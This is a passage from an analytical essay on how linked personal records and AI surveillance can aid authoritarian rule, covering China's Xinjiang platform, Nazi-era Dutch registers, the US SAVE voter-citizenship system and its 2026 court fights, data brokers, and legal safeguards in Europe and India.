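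There is good evidence that the cameras caused the increase. Earlier political arrests didn't predict which counties the government chose, and the number of prisoners had followed almost the same path in the last group of pilot counties as in the others. The result also holds when Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang are excluded. By 2017, however, the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. Surveillance may also lose some of its effect on everyday obedience. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that people in China get used to it and change their minds about the risk of breaking rules.

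Surveillance may hurt even people who take no interest in politics. Xu reasons that a ruler who can identify his opponents can arrest a few people and spend less on welfare payments and other ways of keeping everyone else content. Spending on welfare and agriculture did grow more slowly in areas that had finished the first phase.

Counties with the new cameras also produced about 5% less grain and 10% less of the oil crops than Xu's comparison predicted. Xu treats this as a sign that local governments were supporting farmers less. But the chosen counties may have been urbanising faster than others, in which case urban growth might also explain some of the additional political prisoners. Xu allowed for population and industry in the crop analysis, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

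### Six systems in six countries

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared AI systems in three Western liberal or electoral democracies, Israel, and two autocracies. They looked for features that help officials escape accountability or repress people under any kind of government.

| System | Country | Purpose | What Sania and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
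| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading car number plates | Weak checks on who searches the data and why |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public places | Wide discretion for police and inconsistent procedures |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | More false suspicions against non-Dutch applicants; the city scrapped it |
| Lavender | Israel | Identifying suspected militants in Gaza | A 10% error rate and, according to investigative reports, checks that took 20 seconds; the army says its analysts verify targets |
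| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Policing Xinjiang | Many kinds of linked records and arbitrary signs of guilt |
| Sfera | Russia | Face recognition on the Moscow metro | Police use against protesters |

Sania and colleagues found many of the same dangerous features in democracies and dictatorships, including linked databases, gaps in the law and officials who ignored safeguards. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. They also found that both centralised and fragmented systems can support authoritarian practices.

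The authorities introduced Sfera, one of the centralised systems, as a convenient way to pay for metro journeys, but it also draws on passport records and other public databases. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. Former protesters also reported that police had arrested them pre-emptively just before public holidays. Russia's law on biometric data, such as facial images, exempts the police and security services from its restrictions.

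Flock Safety's network is the most fragmented of the six. Its cameras are in more than 6,000 American cities, and its customers, including businesses and residents' associations, own the data. This makes it hard to say who is responsible for abuse. Federal agents can get around state restrictions through informal arrangements with local police and residents. Officers have to record a reason for each search, but many give reasons too vague to audit. Sania and colleagues cite a 2025 news report that a Texas officer searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion.

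Thousands of customers own separate parts of this network, but an officer who can search them all at once has most of what a central database would provide. The American case therefore supports limiting who can search data more than it supports the view that concentration doesn't matter.

The comparison can't show how often such systems lead to abuse, or whether centralised ones are worse, because it covers only six systems, and Sania and colleagues chose ones with enough public information to study. They also left it to later research to examine which features of a system or country might prevent abuse. SlimmeCheck suggests that such features can be important. Tests by outside evaluators showed that it did worse than the existing method, and city officials used that evidence to shut it down. People in Xinjiang had no such protection from a system that shared some of SlimmeCheck's features.

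### Linked data in Xinjiang

China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform is the fullest known case of a government combining records to control a population. Police in Xinjiang, a region in the far west of China, use it mainly against the Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority. According to Sania and colleagues, it combines biometric and medical data with data on people's locations, electronic messages, use of utilities such as electricity, and sales of second-hand cars. Officials can also record that someone has donated to a mosque or preached without permission. Some of the cameras that feed the platform use software designed to recognise Uyghurs.

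In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app connected to the platform and found that it flagged people for officers to investigate if they used too much electricity or didn't socialise with their neighbours. Officers questioned these people and reported back, and an investigation could end in detention. Outside researchers have estimated that China held a million or more people in camps in Xinjiang in the late 2010s.

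The platform's cameras use advanced AI, but Sania and colleagues report that simple rules determined who was detained. A rule such as "investigate anyone who uses much more electricity than the neighbours" needs electricity records and addresses but no machine learning.

The platform helped the police choose whom to detain, but China still needed people to build and guard the camps. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold studied government job advertisements and found that Xinjiang advertised roughly 100,000 security jobs in one year between 2016 and 2017. Interning people on this scale was also a political decision. Stalin's government deported entire ethnic groups without computers, although it used census records to target some minorities. The platform probably helped police find people faster and watch those who were still free, but nobody knows how many people China would have interned without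 it.

### Population registers under German occupation

The Netherlands shows what can happen when a dictatorship takes over records that a democracy has collected. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) describes how Dutch officials built a population register in the 1930s to follow everybody "from cradle to grave". After Germany invaded in 1940, J. L. Lentz, who ran the registration office, quickly adapted the system to register Jews and Roma. About 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France. Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many refugees avoided registration.

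According to Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden*, the register wasn't a ready-made list of victims, because it recorded whether people belonged to a Jewish congregation, while the Germans defined Jews by their grandparents. Lentz warned the Germans that tracing everybody's ancestry would take years, so in January 1941 they ordered anyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to come forward. Very few people refused, partly because many assumed that the authorities could easily find the information anyway.

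Dutch officials counted 140,001 people whom the Germans classed as full Jews. They marked these people's cards in the register with a J and a small clip, and kept the addresses up to date. In 1942 the municipalities sent lists of names and addresses to the German office that organised the deportations. Most Jews then received a summons by post or were at home when the police came for them.

Registration would account for about 46,000 deaths if it explained the whole difference between the Dutch and Belgian death rates, but historians have other explanations. Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German website on teaching history, notes that the German army controlled Belgium, whereas a civilian Nazi official, Arthur Seyss-Inquart, governed the Netherlands. France was much larger, and Germany left part of it unoccupied until November 1942, so Jews there had more places to hide.

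Local police also made a difference. The Germans left daily administration in all three countries to local officials where they could, according to *General Introduction Part II* by EHRI, a European network for Holocaust research. The death rate was 65% in Antwerp but 37% in Brussels, where the police were more reluctant to help the Germans. In Amsterdam, a collaborating police chief had his officers fetch thousands of Jews from their homes in the evenings.

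Historians disagree about how much registration differed between Belgium and the Netherlands. Lernen aus der Geschichte describes it as far less systematic in Belgium. Tammes thinks the difference was too small to explain the gap in death rates, since all Belgian municipalities cooperated and Antwerp hired 40 temporary staff to help.

Tammes also compared 21 countries and areas that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it, and found no significant connection between registration and the proportion of Jews killed. Denmark had no registration, and more than 90% of its Jews survived, mostly because resistance groups took about 7,200 people to Sweden by boat. But in much of Eastern Europe, German squads and local collaborators killed 90% or more of the Jews without registering them first. Every Dutch municipality registered its Jews, yet survival rates varied widely. The province of Zeeland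 started registering early and had the highest survival rate.

These comparisons show that the Nazis could commit genocide without registers, and that other factors mattered a lot. They are much weaker evidence that registers made no difference. Police need a list of addresses to find particular families in a large city, even though soldiers can shoot a whole community without one. And because every Dutch municipality had a register, comparing municipalities can't show what would have happened without one. The refugees are a better comparison, since they lived in the same country under the same police. But many had already fled from the Nazis once, and may have been quicker to hide for that reason.

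Records can also remain dangerous for decades. Belgian colonial officials in Rwanda used a population register in the 1930s to fix people's identities as Hutu or Tutsi. The system stayed in use after independence, and in 1994 the organisers of the genocide used it to help plan the killing.

Democracies have misused population records too. Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US Census Bureau began publishing special tables on Japanese Americans. It later gave the army maps showing how many lived on each city block, which helped the army remove them to internment camps. In 2001 Seltzer and Anderson had no definite proof that the bureau had also handed over individual records, but in 2007 they published evidence that it had given the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington. This was a grave authoritarian practice, but the United States continued to hold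 elections and didn't become a dictatorship.

### Informers and unshared files

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in his book *The Sentinel State* (2024) that surveillance in China still depends heavily on people. He estimates that roughly 1% of the population informs for the authorities, which would be about 14 million people. That is about half the share Harari gave for agents and informers in communist Romania. Neighbours and colleagues can report conversations that no camera or phone recorded, and police still have to visit suspects to persuade or threaten them.

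In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen similarly describe the Chinese system as a combination of digital technology and grassroots organisations. Beraja and colleagues found a fall in police hiring, which suggests that technology has begun to replace some officers. But China is still far from a dictatorship that needs hardly anyone's cooperation.

Pei also points out that a dictator has reason to fear his own secret police. An agency with detailed data on everyone would know a lot about the dictator and his ministers, and its head could become a rival. China's Communist Party therefore divides surveillance among several organisations. A would-be dictator might benefit from concentrating data, then prefer to split it up once in power.

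Chinese officials have their own reasons not to share data, because an agency that does may lose influence or have to admit that its records are poor. For years officials have complained of "information islands", databases that other agencies can't use. Early in the pandemic, provinces ran separate health codes, and travellers often needed a new one when they entered another province. The Xinjiang platform and the Golden Shield show that the government can overcome these problems when it makes this enough of a priority. Studies of partly connected systems may therefore underestimate what a fully connected one could do.

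Comparing whole countries is harder still because of reverse causation. If dictatorships with more surveillance last longer, this could be because surveillance protects them, or because secure rulers have more time and money to build it. Within China, researchers can use the weather and the gradual introduction of the Golden Shield to help separate cause from effect, but they have nothing similar for comparisons between countries. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a survey of work on digital dictatorship, therefore calls for more comparative research.

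### Can surveillance turn a democracy into a dictatorship?

Research on exports offers some evidence from outside China. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition companies. In another 2023 paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. These countries' political institutions also tended to get worse at around the same time.

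This could mean that surveillance helps elected leaders weaken democracy. But a leader who already plans to take over the courts may buy cameras to prepare for protests, in which case the purchase is a result of the decline rather than its cause. Some sellers are also from outside China. The records of international deals that Beraja and colleagues used include an Israeli system for Brazil's federal police and German security equipment for a bridge between Hong Kong and mainland China.

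Venezuela is a clearer case of an elected government using data against its opponents. In 2004, President Hugo Chávez's government identified several million voters who had tried to remove him through a recall referendum, and distributed their names throughout the bureaucracy in an easy-to-use program called Maisanta. Xu cites research which found that earnings fell by 5% among voters identified as Chávez's opponents, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

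Chávez's government needed only a list of names and control over public jobs to punish people for using a democratic procedure. It didn't need AI or a file on every part of their lives. The punishment gave others a reason not to sign the next petition. His allies also enlarged the Supreme Court in 2004 and filled the new seats, and he later gained more control over the media. The list probably helped him, but nobody can know whether Venezuelan democracy would have survived without it.

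Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland have given residents personal identity numbers for half a century or more, which makes it easy to link tax, health and other records. All four are still democracies, so linked data is not enough by itself to produce a dictatorship.

Linking records could still make dictatorship more likely. Suppose a rich democracy normally has a 0.1% chance of breaking down each year, and linked records double this to 0.2%. Over 50 years, the chance that all four countries remain democracies would be 82% without the added risk and 67% with it. All four would probably survive in either case, so their survival is weak evidence about whether linked records double the risk. It is even weaker evidence about how a dictator who came to power some other way could use the records, as the Germans did in the Netherlands.

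## Are democracies concentrating data, and does the law stop them?

The Nordic countries linked their records openly, under laws their parliaments passed. The United States chose to keep its federal agencies' files separate and has had a law for this purpose since 1974. In 2025 the federal government linked two of its largest sets of records anyway and let states use them to check the citizenship of tens of millions of voters. The lawsuits that followed are a good test of how well such a law can keep records separate.

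### The data centre that Congress rejected

In the mid-1960s a group of economists wanted the federal government to build a computerised National Data Center. Different agencies kept tax, census and social security records on their own tapes, so someone studying poverty, for example, couldn't easily use them together. Carl Kaysen, who had led a government task force on the idea, told the Senate in 1967 that the centre would have to identify individuals, most likely by Social Security number. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan recounts in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) that the proposal ended after a public outcry and hostile hearings in Congress.

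The agencies went on computerising their own files, and the Watergate scandal showed that a president might want to use such files against political opponents. In 1972 Richard Nixon's lawyer gave the head of the tax agency a list of opponents to investigate, but the agency head refused. The White House wouldn't have needed his cooperation if it had held its own copy of the tax records.

Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974, four months after Nixon resigned. The Act generally bars a federal agency from giving a person's record to another agency without that person's consent. The agency must also keep records accurate enough to be fair to the people in them. Before it uses records in a new way, it must publish a notice and give the public at least 30 days to comment.

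The main exception is for a "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. That requirement is a form of *purpose limitation*, the rule that data collected for one purpose can't be used for another without new authority. But agencies write their own lists of routine uses, so the exception can become very wide.

In 1988 Congress added a requirement that agencies have a written agreement before they match records by computer. It also said that nothing in the new law authorised a national data bank combining different agencies' records. Congress could still authorise one in another law, and the Trump administration argues that it did so in 1996.

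### How a benefits check became a check on voters

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system. Congress created it in 1986 so agencies could check whether an immigrant qualified for public benefits. For almost 40 years, officials generally looked up one person at a time, using an immigration number. They couldn't check most people born in the United States, because DHS had no immigration records on them.

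On 25 March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give state officials a free way to check voters' citizenship, and told the Social Security Administration (SSA) to make its databases available. The two agencies launched the new version of SAVE on 22 May, about eight weeks later. According to the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, a check now works like this:

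1. A state uploads a list of voters with their names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers.
2. DHS passes the list to the SSA, which compares it with its own files.
3. The SSA reports whether the details match, and whether its files show each person as a citizen, foreign-born or dead. If the state supplied only part of somebody's number, the SSA gives DHS the whole number for its own records.
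4. DHS tells the state whether it could confirm each person's citizenship. If it couldn't, it may tell the state to ask the voter for proof.

Between the last two steps, DHS may also search 16 other federal systems and have an analyst look at the case, according to D. John Sauer's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*. As solicitor general, Sauer represents the government in the Supreme Court.

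By April 2026, states had checked more than 60 million voters through SAVE, which flagged 21,000 of them (about one in 2,900) as potential noncitizens, according to NHPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (2026). The Associated Press counted at least 67 million registrations by mid-May, mostly from Republican-controlled states, according to PBS News' *Critics fear a midterm purge as the Trump administration promotes program* (2026). Some of those states gave flagged voters a month to prove they were eligible, while others suspended their registrations immediately.

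The agencies published the notices the Privacy Act requires only after the League of Women Voters and the privacy group EPIC sued them in September 2025. Tens of thousands of people sent in objections, but the agencies did not change their plans.

### Accurate rolls or repurposed records?

The government has a reasonable case for the new system. States must by law keep their voter rolls accurate, and the 1996 law requires DHS to answer when a state asks about somebody's citizenship. The old version of SAVE often couldn't answer because the state didn't have the person's immigration number. The new one handled more than a million requests a day, many of them about public benefits. The government says the system follows Congress's instruction to "break down information silos", according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information*.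 Checking records the government already has is also less trouble for most voters than finding a birth certificate.

The challengers' first objection is that SAVE makes predictable mistakes. Many immigrants get a Social Security number before they become citizens, and the SSA doesn't require them to report the change, so its files may list a citizen as a foreigner for decades. This matters far more for voting than for paying pensions. DHS had warned internally that the data could give "incomplete or false results".

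Anthony Nel was born in South Africa and became a citizen as a teenager, when his parents did. Texas ran its voter list through SAVE, which flagged him along with more than 2,700 others, and the authorities removed him from the rolls when he didn't answer a letter in time. He later renewed his passport, proved his citizenship and voted in the spring primaries. Reporters found at least 87 Texans whom SAVE had wrongly flagged, according to The New Republic's *Supreme Court Hands Trump Huge Win in Quest to Make Voting Harder*. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in Travis County, which includes Austin, a quarter of the flagged voters had already proved their citizenship.

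As in the search for a few organisers among millions, a system can be very accurate overall and still make mistakes on this scale. If SAVE wrongly flagged only one citizen in 10,000, that would be 6,000 people among 60 million voters, more than a quarter of the 21,000 it actually flagged. Because these mistakes fall almost entirely on naturalised citizens, they could change who votes as well as how many people vote.

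The second objection is that people gave the SSA their details so that they could work and draw a pension, and didn't agree to let DHS use those details to check their right to vote. This objection would hold even if SAVE were perfectly accurate, though people who object only to false matches might accept it once the SSA had corrected its files.

### Three courts in four months

Sooknanan ruled on 22 June 2026 that the new SAVE broke the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act and the law on how agencies make decisions, and that DHS had no authority to build it. In her view, Congress had acted decades earlier to prevent "precisely this type of centralized data bank". DHS disabled the new features. But Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio had settled an earlier lawsuit in return for access to them, and a judge in Florida ordered DHS to restore that access. For much of the summer, those four states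 had the new system while the rest of the country had the old one (Martinez, 2026, *Federal Appeals Court Declines to Revive DHS's Overhauled Voter Database*).

On 4 September the appeals court refused, by two votes to one, to revive the system while it considered the case, mainly because the government had made its most important argument about the Social Security Act only after losing. The majority also didn't find that argument strong enough.

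The judges also addressed Sauer's argument that SAVE harms nobody because it never identifies anyone as a foreigner and leaves every decision to the states. They pointed out that states run these checks because they intend to act on the results, and that Texas had done so. By this reasoning, the federal government can be responsible for an injury that a state predictably inflicts with federal data.

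The Supreme Court suspended Sooknanan's ruling on 25 September, apparently by six votes to three. According to Reichmann, in *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms*, the majority thought the government would probably win the case under the 1996 law. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the court was interpreting two provisions for the first time without full briefing or a hearing, and was ignoring the harm to lawful voters.

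The Supreme Court docket for *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) shows that the order lasts only until the appeals court has decided the case and the justices have dealt with any further appeal. The courts could still find the system illegal. But officials built it in eight weeks, and it ran for 13 months before a judge stopped it. It was running again three months later, so lawsuits alone are a slow defence.

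The majority played down the effect on voters because federal law bars states from systematically purging their rolls in the 90 days before a federal election. That protection ended with the midterms. Most states have no federal primary until 2028, so they now have more than a year in which they can use bulk checks to remove voters.

### Before and after the midterms

States run American elections and keep the voter rolls, so the federal government needs their files to check every voter. The Justice Department had asked at least 48 states for detailed rolls, according to Mother Jones' *The Federal Database That Could Upend the Midterm Elections* (2026). Protect Democracy's *The SAVE tool, explained* calls state control of these files a "firewall", and some states refused to hand over unredacted copies. In October a federal judge ruled that sending millions of voters' data to DHS was illegal,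 as News From The States' *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026) reports. The department has appealed.

The government also made its own lists of suspected noncitizens and sent them to states that hadn't asked for them. In July it told California that nearly 200,000 might be on its rolls. By October the number was about 20,000, and the Justice Department sued to have their ballots set aside. NDTV's *Trump Tried To 'Interfere' In US Polls With 'Non-Citizen Voters' List* reports that when Los Angeles County checked 200 of the names, 38.9% of the records that gave a birthplace showed a birth in the United States. In Nevada the government cut a list of nearly 16,000 names to 185 by hand, and all 185 people turned out to be citizens.

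Judges refused to set the Californian ballots aside, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene on 2 November, the day before the election. On the same day, Judge Tanya Chutkan in Washington temporarily barred the government from sending states lists of people to investigate, according to The Straits Times' *Judge blocks Trump administration from pressuring states over non-citizen voting*. Her order is compatible with the Supreme Court's stay of 25 September because states may still ask DHS about their own voters, even though DHS may not send them such lists for now.

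The Justice Department dropped its California lawsuit within days of the election but kept its subpoenas to several Californian counties, and the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that investigations would continue (Joffe-Block, *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue*, 2026). Democrats in Congress may hold hearings on how DHS made its lists. On 8 December the Supreme Court is due to hear a case about whether Arizona may demand documentary proof of citizenship from new voters and remove suspected noncitizens in the 90 days before a federal election, according to Freedom Bunker's *One Noncitizen Voted 16 Times* (2026). In August the Court allowed the government, for now, to carry out an executive order under which DHS would compile a list of citizens in each state (*Trump v. California*, 2026).

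Noncitizens sometimes vote, but investigators have found few cases. *Inside Trump's Failed Hunt For Noncitizen Voters* (Fifield, 2026) reports that investigators in Minnesota subpoenaed records on about 130 people and referred one for prosecution. The federal effort was therefore out of proportion to the problem. Officials also threatened Californian election staff, warning that anyone who knowingly counted ballots from people on the list risked becoming an accomplice to a crime.

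The president's party still lost the midterms, so linked records didn't let it control the result. Independent judges and state officials obstructed the use of those records. But the lists had flaws that even government lawyers admitted, which helped the judges and officials. It might have been harder to persuade a judge to block an accurate list, even if officials had used it just as selectively.

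SAVE also covers only a small part of the data the government can now combine. Reichmann describes a separate "data lake" at the immigration agency, which holds Social Security numbers, biometric data, and tax, employment and medical records, among other data. It is meant for information about immigrants but includes millions of Americans' Social Security numbers. The data lake is much more like the data centre of the 1960s than a voter check is.

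### Records that agencies can buy

An agency that wants to know where people go can buy the data instead of collecting it. Phone apps collect location data for advertisers, and data brokers repackage it and sell it to anyone who will pay. Bang and Gallagher report in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* that the Defense Department has bought browsing and location data, and that Senator Ron Wyden has named the tax agency, the FBI and the border agency as other buyers.

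American law restricts the government more when it demands personal data than when it buys it. The Supreme Court decided in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location history from a phone company. But American agencies regard data sold on the open market as publicly available, so they believe they can buy similar information without a warrant. According to a 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, such data can reveal intimate details of people's lives, and officials could misuse it. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to require a court order for obtaining this data, but the Senate never voted on it.

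Brokers often sell the records without names, but this offers little protection. A phone that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one courthouse probably belongs to a judge, and a property register may show which judge. If the phone also visits a cancer clinic on Thursdays, the buyer can guess that she is being treated for cancer, which she may not have told her colleagues.

Until recently, the work of combining such records limited how many people an agency could profile. If an analyst needs four hours to profile one person, a million profiles would take 2,000 analysts a full year. A language model can do most of this work in minutes, and an agency can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Models can also draw conclusions that appear in none of the records. Sauvik Das, who studies privacy at Carnegie Mellon University, told Bang and Gallagher that models can infer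 personality traits and political leanings.

Buying data from brokers is another form of record linkage, but the records can stay with a dozen brokers until an official wants them. A ban on one central database would therefore not prevent this. The Privacy Act may apply once an agency has added the purchased data to its own files, but it doesn't stop brokers from collecting or selling the data.

### Anthropic's refusal

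The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 was partly about this kind of analysis. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency (NSA) use its models on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Bang and Gallagher. It wouldn't agree to the bulk collection and analysis of unclassified commercial data on Americans. Amodei wrote that AI could turn scattered, harmless-looking data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". He argued that where this was legal, it was only because the law hadn't caught up.

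The Pentagon replied that it should be free to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. A serious argument for this position is that voters can remove a president and members of Congress but not Amodei, so letting an army's suppliers choose its missions creates a different accountability problem. However, "lawful" is a weak limit here because Congress has written so few rules about bought data.

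The US government told agencies to drop Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favour on 27 August 2026. She found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its models, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She ruled that the measures violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

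The ruling protects a company that speaks out, but it may not protect one that refuses without speaking out. Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Lin left open whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are protected speech. A second case, about a different rule that the Pentagon used against Anthropic, was still pending in the appeals court in Washington, and the government was expected to challenge Lin's decision too.

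The case also did not restrict what the Pentagon may buy or analyse, since it was about how the government had punished a supplier. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of that punishment. An agency could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no supplier can object. Anthropic's refusal drew attention to a gap in the law, but only Congress or the courts can close it.

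### What companies already hold

Data is concentrated in private companies, some of which hold more revealing records than most government agencies do. Google alone may have records of what a person searches for, where she drives, whom she emails and what she asks its chatbot. Chatbot records are especially sensitive because people explain themselves in them. An hour's conversation about a divorce may reveal details of the marriage, the finances and an affair that a search for "divorce lawyer" would not.

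A company has no police force or prisons, so it can't become a dictatorship by itself. It could try to influence an election or blackmail an official, but the greater danger for political freedom is probably that a government will get the records. In the United States it can do so in several ways:

| Method | What the government generally needs | What it can get |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for one person's records | A warrant for the content of messages, but less for basic account details | A suspect's emails, searches or chats |
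| Search of all users' records | A warrant that names a place and time, or a search term | Everybody who was there or who typed those words |
| Foreign intelligence surveillance | A secret court's approval of the programme, without a warrant for each foreign target | Foreigners' messages, including those they exchange with Americans |
| Purchase | A contract with a broker | Location and browsing records |
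| Secret access | Approval within the executive branch, for some operations abroad | Whatever passes along a tapped cable |

The second method shows why a large store of records is both useful and dangerous. After an arson attack killed five people in Denver in 2020, detectives had no suspects. They got a warrant requiring Google to find out who had searched for the house's address, which led them to three teenagers. The police solved the crime, but Google had to search the records of a vast number of innocent people. A government could use the same method to find everybody who had looked up the time and place of a protest.

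Secrecy makes abuse harder to challenge. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans from their phone companies. A secret court had approved the programme, and most of the people affected didn't know about it, so they couldn't sue. Documents from Snowden also showed that the NSA had tapped cables between Google's data centres abroad, although it could already obtain some of Google's data by legal order.

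A court can override a company's promises about user data. In 2025 a judge hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. The order had nothing to do with surveillance, and it ended after a few months.

### Europe and India

The European Union has stricter rules than the United States. Its General Data Protection Regulation has applied purpose limitation to companies and most public bodies since 2018, and independent regulators enforce it. A broker that sold app users' locations to the police would need a legal basis for collecting the data and another for passing it on. Courts have also stopped governments from linking records. In 2020 a Dutch court halted SyRI, a system that combined tax, benefits, housing and other data to predict fraud,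 because people couldn't find out how it judged them.

The regulation has wide exemptions, though. It largely excludes national security, which remains the responsibility of each member state, and the police follow a separate law that allows more secrecy. The EU's highest court has partly filled the gap since 2014 by ruling against laws that make phone and internet companies store data about everyone's communications, but it lets governments order this for a limited time when national security is under serious threat. The EU is also linking its own databases on borders, visas and asylum, which mainly cover people from outside the EU. European law therefore protects a Dutch benefits claimant better than an asylum seeker or someone an intelligence agency is watching.

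India has built a central identity system on a scale no Western democracy has tried. Aadhaar gives each resident a 12-digit number tied to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph, and more than 1.3 billion people have enrolled. It lets people without a birth certificate prove who they are and makes it harder to collect the same benefit twice. But people whose fingerprints have worn away through manual work have sometimes gone without their food rations because a scanner didn't recognise them.

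The central database holds few kinds of information. It can confirm that a fingerprint matches a number, but it doesn't contain bank balances or medical histories. The greater risk, as with the Nordic identity numbers, comes from many other databases using the same number.

India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar in 2018 by four votes to one, but limited its uses. The government could require it for welfare and tax, but not for bank accounts or mobile phones, and the court struck down a provision that had let private companies demand it. But the next year Parliament let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar if the customer agrees. A 2023 data protection law allows the government to exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order.

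Aadhaar covers almost all residents of India, including noncitizens, so it can't be used to check citizenship, which is what SAVE was built to do. India has separately been revising its voter rolls. NDTV reports that officials have removed about 130 million names and that the Election Commission hasn't published how many belonged to noncitizens.

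## What would keep personal data dispersed, within and across borders?

Harari gave his three rules to a television audience, and none of them would work as law without changes. A legislator would have to decide exactly what each one forbids.

### The three rules as law

The first rule, that data should help the person it comes from and not manipulate them, is much like a duty doctors and lawyers already have. The American law professor Jack Balkin has proposed a similar duty for companies that hold personal data, which would make them "information fiduciaries". A health app that sold data about its users' anxieties to a casino would then break the law. The EU has narrower rules. Online platforms may not use profiles to advertise to children, and the AI Act bans manipulative AI that is likely to cause significant harm.

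The first rule is a poor fit for governments. A tax inspector who catches someone cheating hasn't helped that person, but most people want inspectors to keep doing it. Officials can also describe almost anything as help. China's government, for example, called the camps in Xinjiang vocational training centres. Purpose limitation is easier to enforce because a judge can compare what an agency does with the purpose it stated, without deciding what is good for the citizen.

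Laws on freedom of information and on officials' financial interests partly implement the second rule by letting the public watch "the people at the top". For many of their records, residents of Estonia can check online which agencies have looked them up. Luxembourg signed a European convention on access to official documents on 2 November, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026).

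But the people at the top include the judges, politicians and officers whose files Harari worries about. A public register of every judge's debts, travel and relationships would help blackmailers. The law should therefore expose how officials use their power and leave most of their private lives alone. Even then, security agencies are usually exempt from much of such a law, and someone who discovers an improper search still needs a court that will hear her complaint.

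Portugal's constitution comes close to the third rule by forbidding the state to give citizens a single national number. The EU's Digital Markets Act stops the largest platforms from combining personal data across their services without consent. Since officials can link separate databases, a workable third rule would likewise limit which records anyone may join and for what purpose, wherever the records are stored.

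### Collecting less and deleting sooner

A dictator can't misuse data that nobody collected. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the fallen government's pay system for soldiers and police held about half a million records. They included the names of recruits' fathers and grandfathers, the tribal elders who had vouched for them, and their favourite fruit. The United States had paid for the system to stop commanders from drawing wages for soldiers who didn't exist, so its designers had some reason to ask about families, but no good reason to ask about fruit.

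Deleting old records limits what a new ruler inherits. If a metro keeps journey records for 30 days instead of five years, a government that seizes them can reconstruct one month of someone's travel instead of sixty. But the operator has to destroy every copy, including backups and copies it has shared. And some records, such as medical histories, are useful because they are old.

During the pandemic, contact-tracing apps differed in how much access they gave governments to people's contacts. Apple and Google designed a system in which phones exchanged random codes and each phone checked whether any it had received came from an infected person, so health authorities didn't need a list of anyone's contacts. Singapore's app also stored contacts on the phone, but the government could decode them once a user had uploaded them. Ministers had said the data was only for tracing infections, but in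 January 2021 the government admitted that the police could demand it for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited such use to serious crimes. Under the Apple and Google design, the police couldn't have demanded a list of contacts from the health authorities, regardless of what ministers had promised.

### Regulators and separate custody

Purpose limitation protects records that somebody needs to keep, but it requires a regulator whom the government can't easily dismiss. Hungary ended its data protection commissioner's term early, at the start of 2012, and replaced his office with a new authority. The EU's highest court ruled in 2014 that ending his term early was illegal, but he didn't get his job back.

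Legislators can also relax the rules openly. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position on changes to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), the changes would allow developers to use sensitive data for AI in certain cases, with safeguards. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position.

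*Separate custody* means that different bodies hold different records and no single official can join them. PYMNTS's *Implementing Data Governance Frameworks*, a summary of a World Bank article, recommends setting rules centrally while leaving each institution responsible for its own data. One of its examples is Estonia, where agencies keep their own databases and answer each other's queries over a shared network. This avoids a single central file, but an official with permission to query ten databases could still combine their records into one.

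Austria's ID number system makes joining records harder. It gives each person a different number in each area of government, such as tax or health, and calculates these from a master number in a way that nobody can reverse. A tax official who obtained a health file couldn't match it to a tax record by number. But whoever controls the master numbers could, and Austria has moved that control from its data protection authority to a government ministry.

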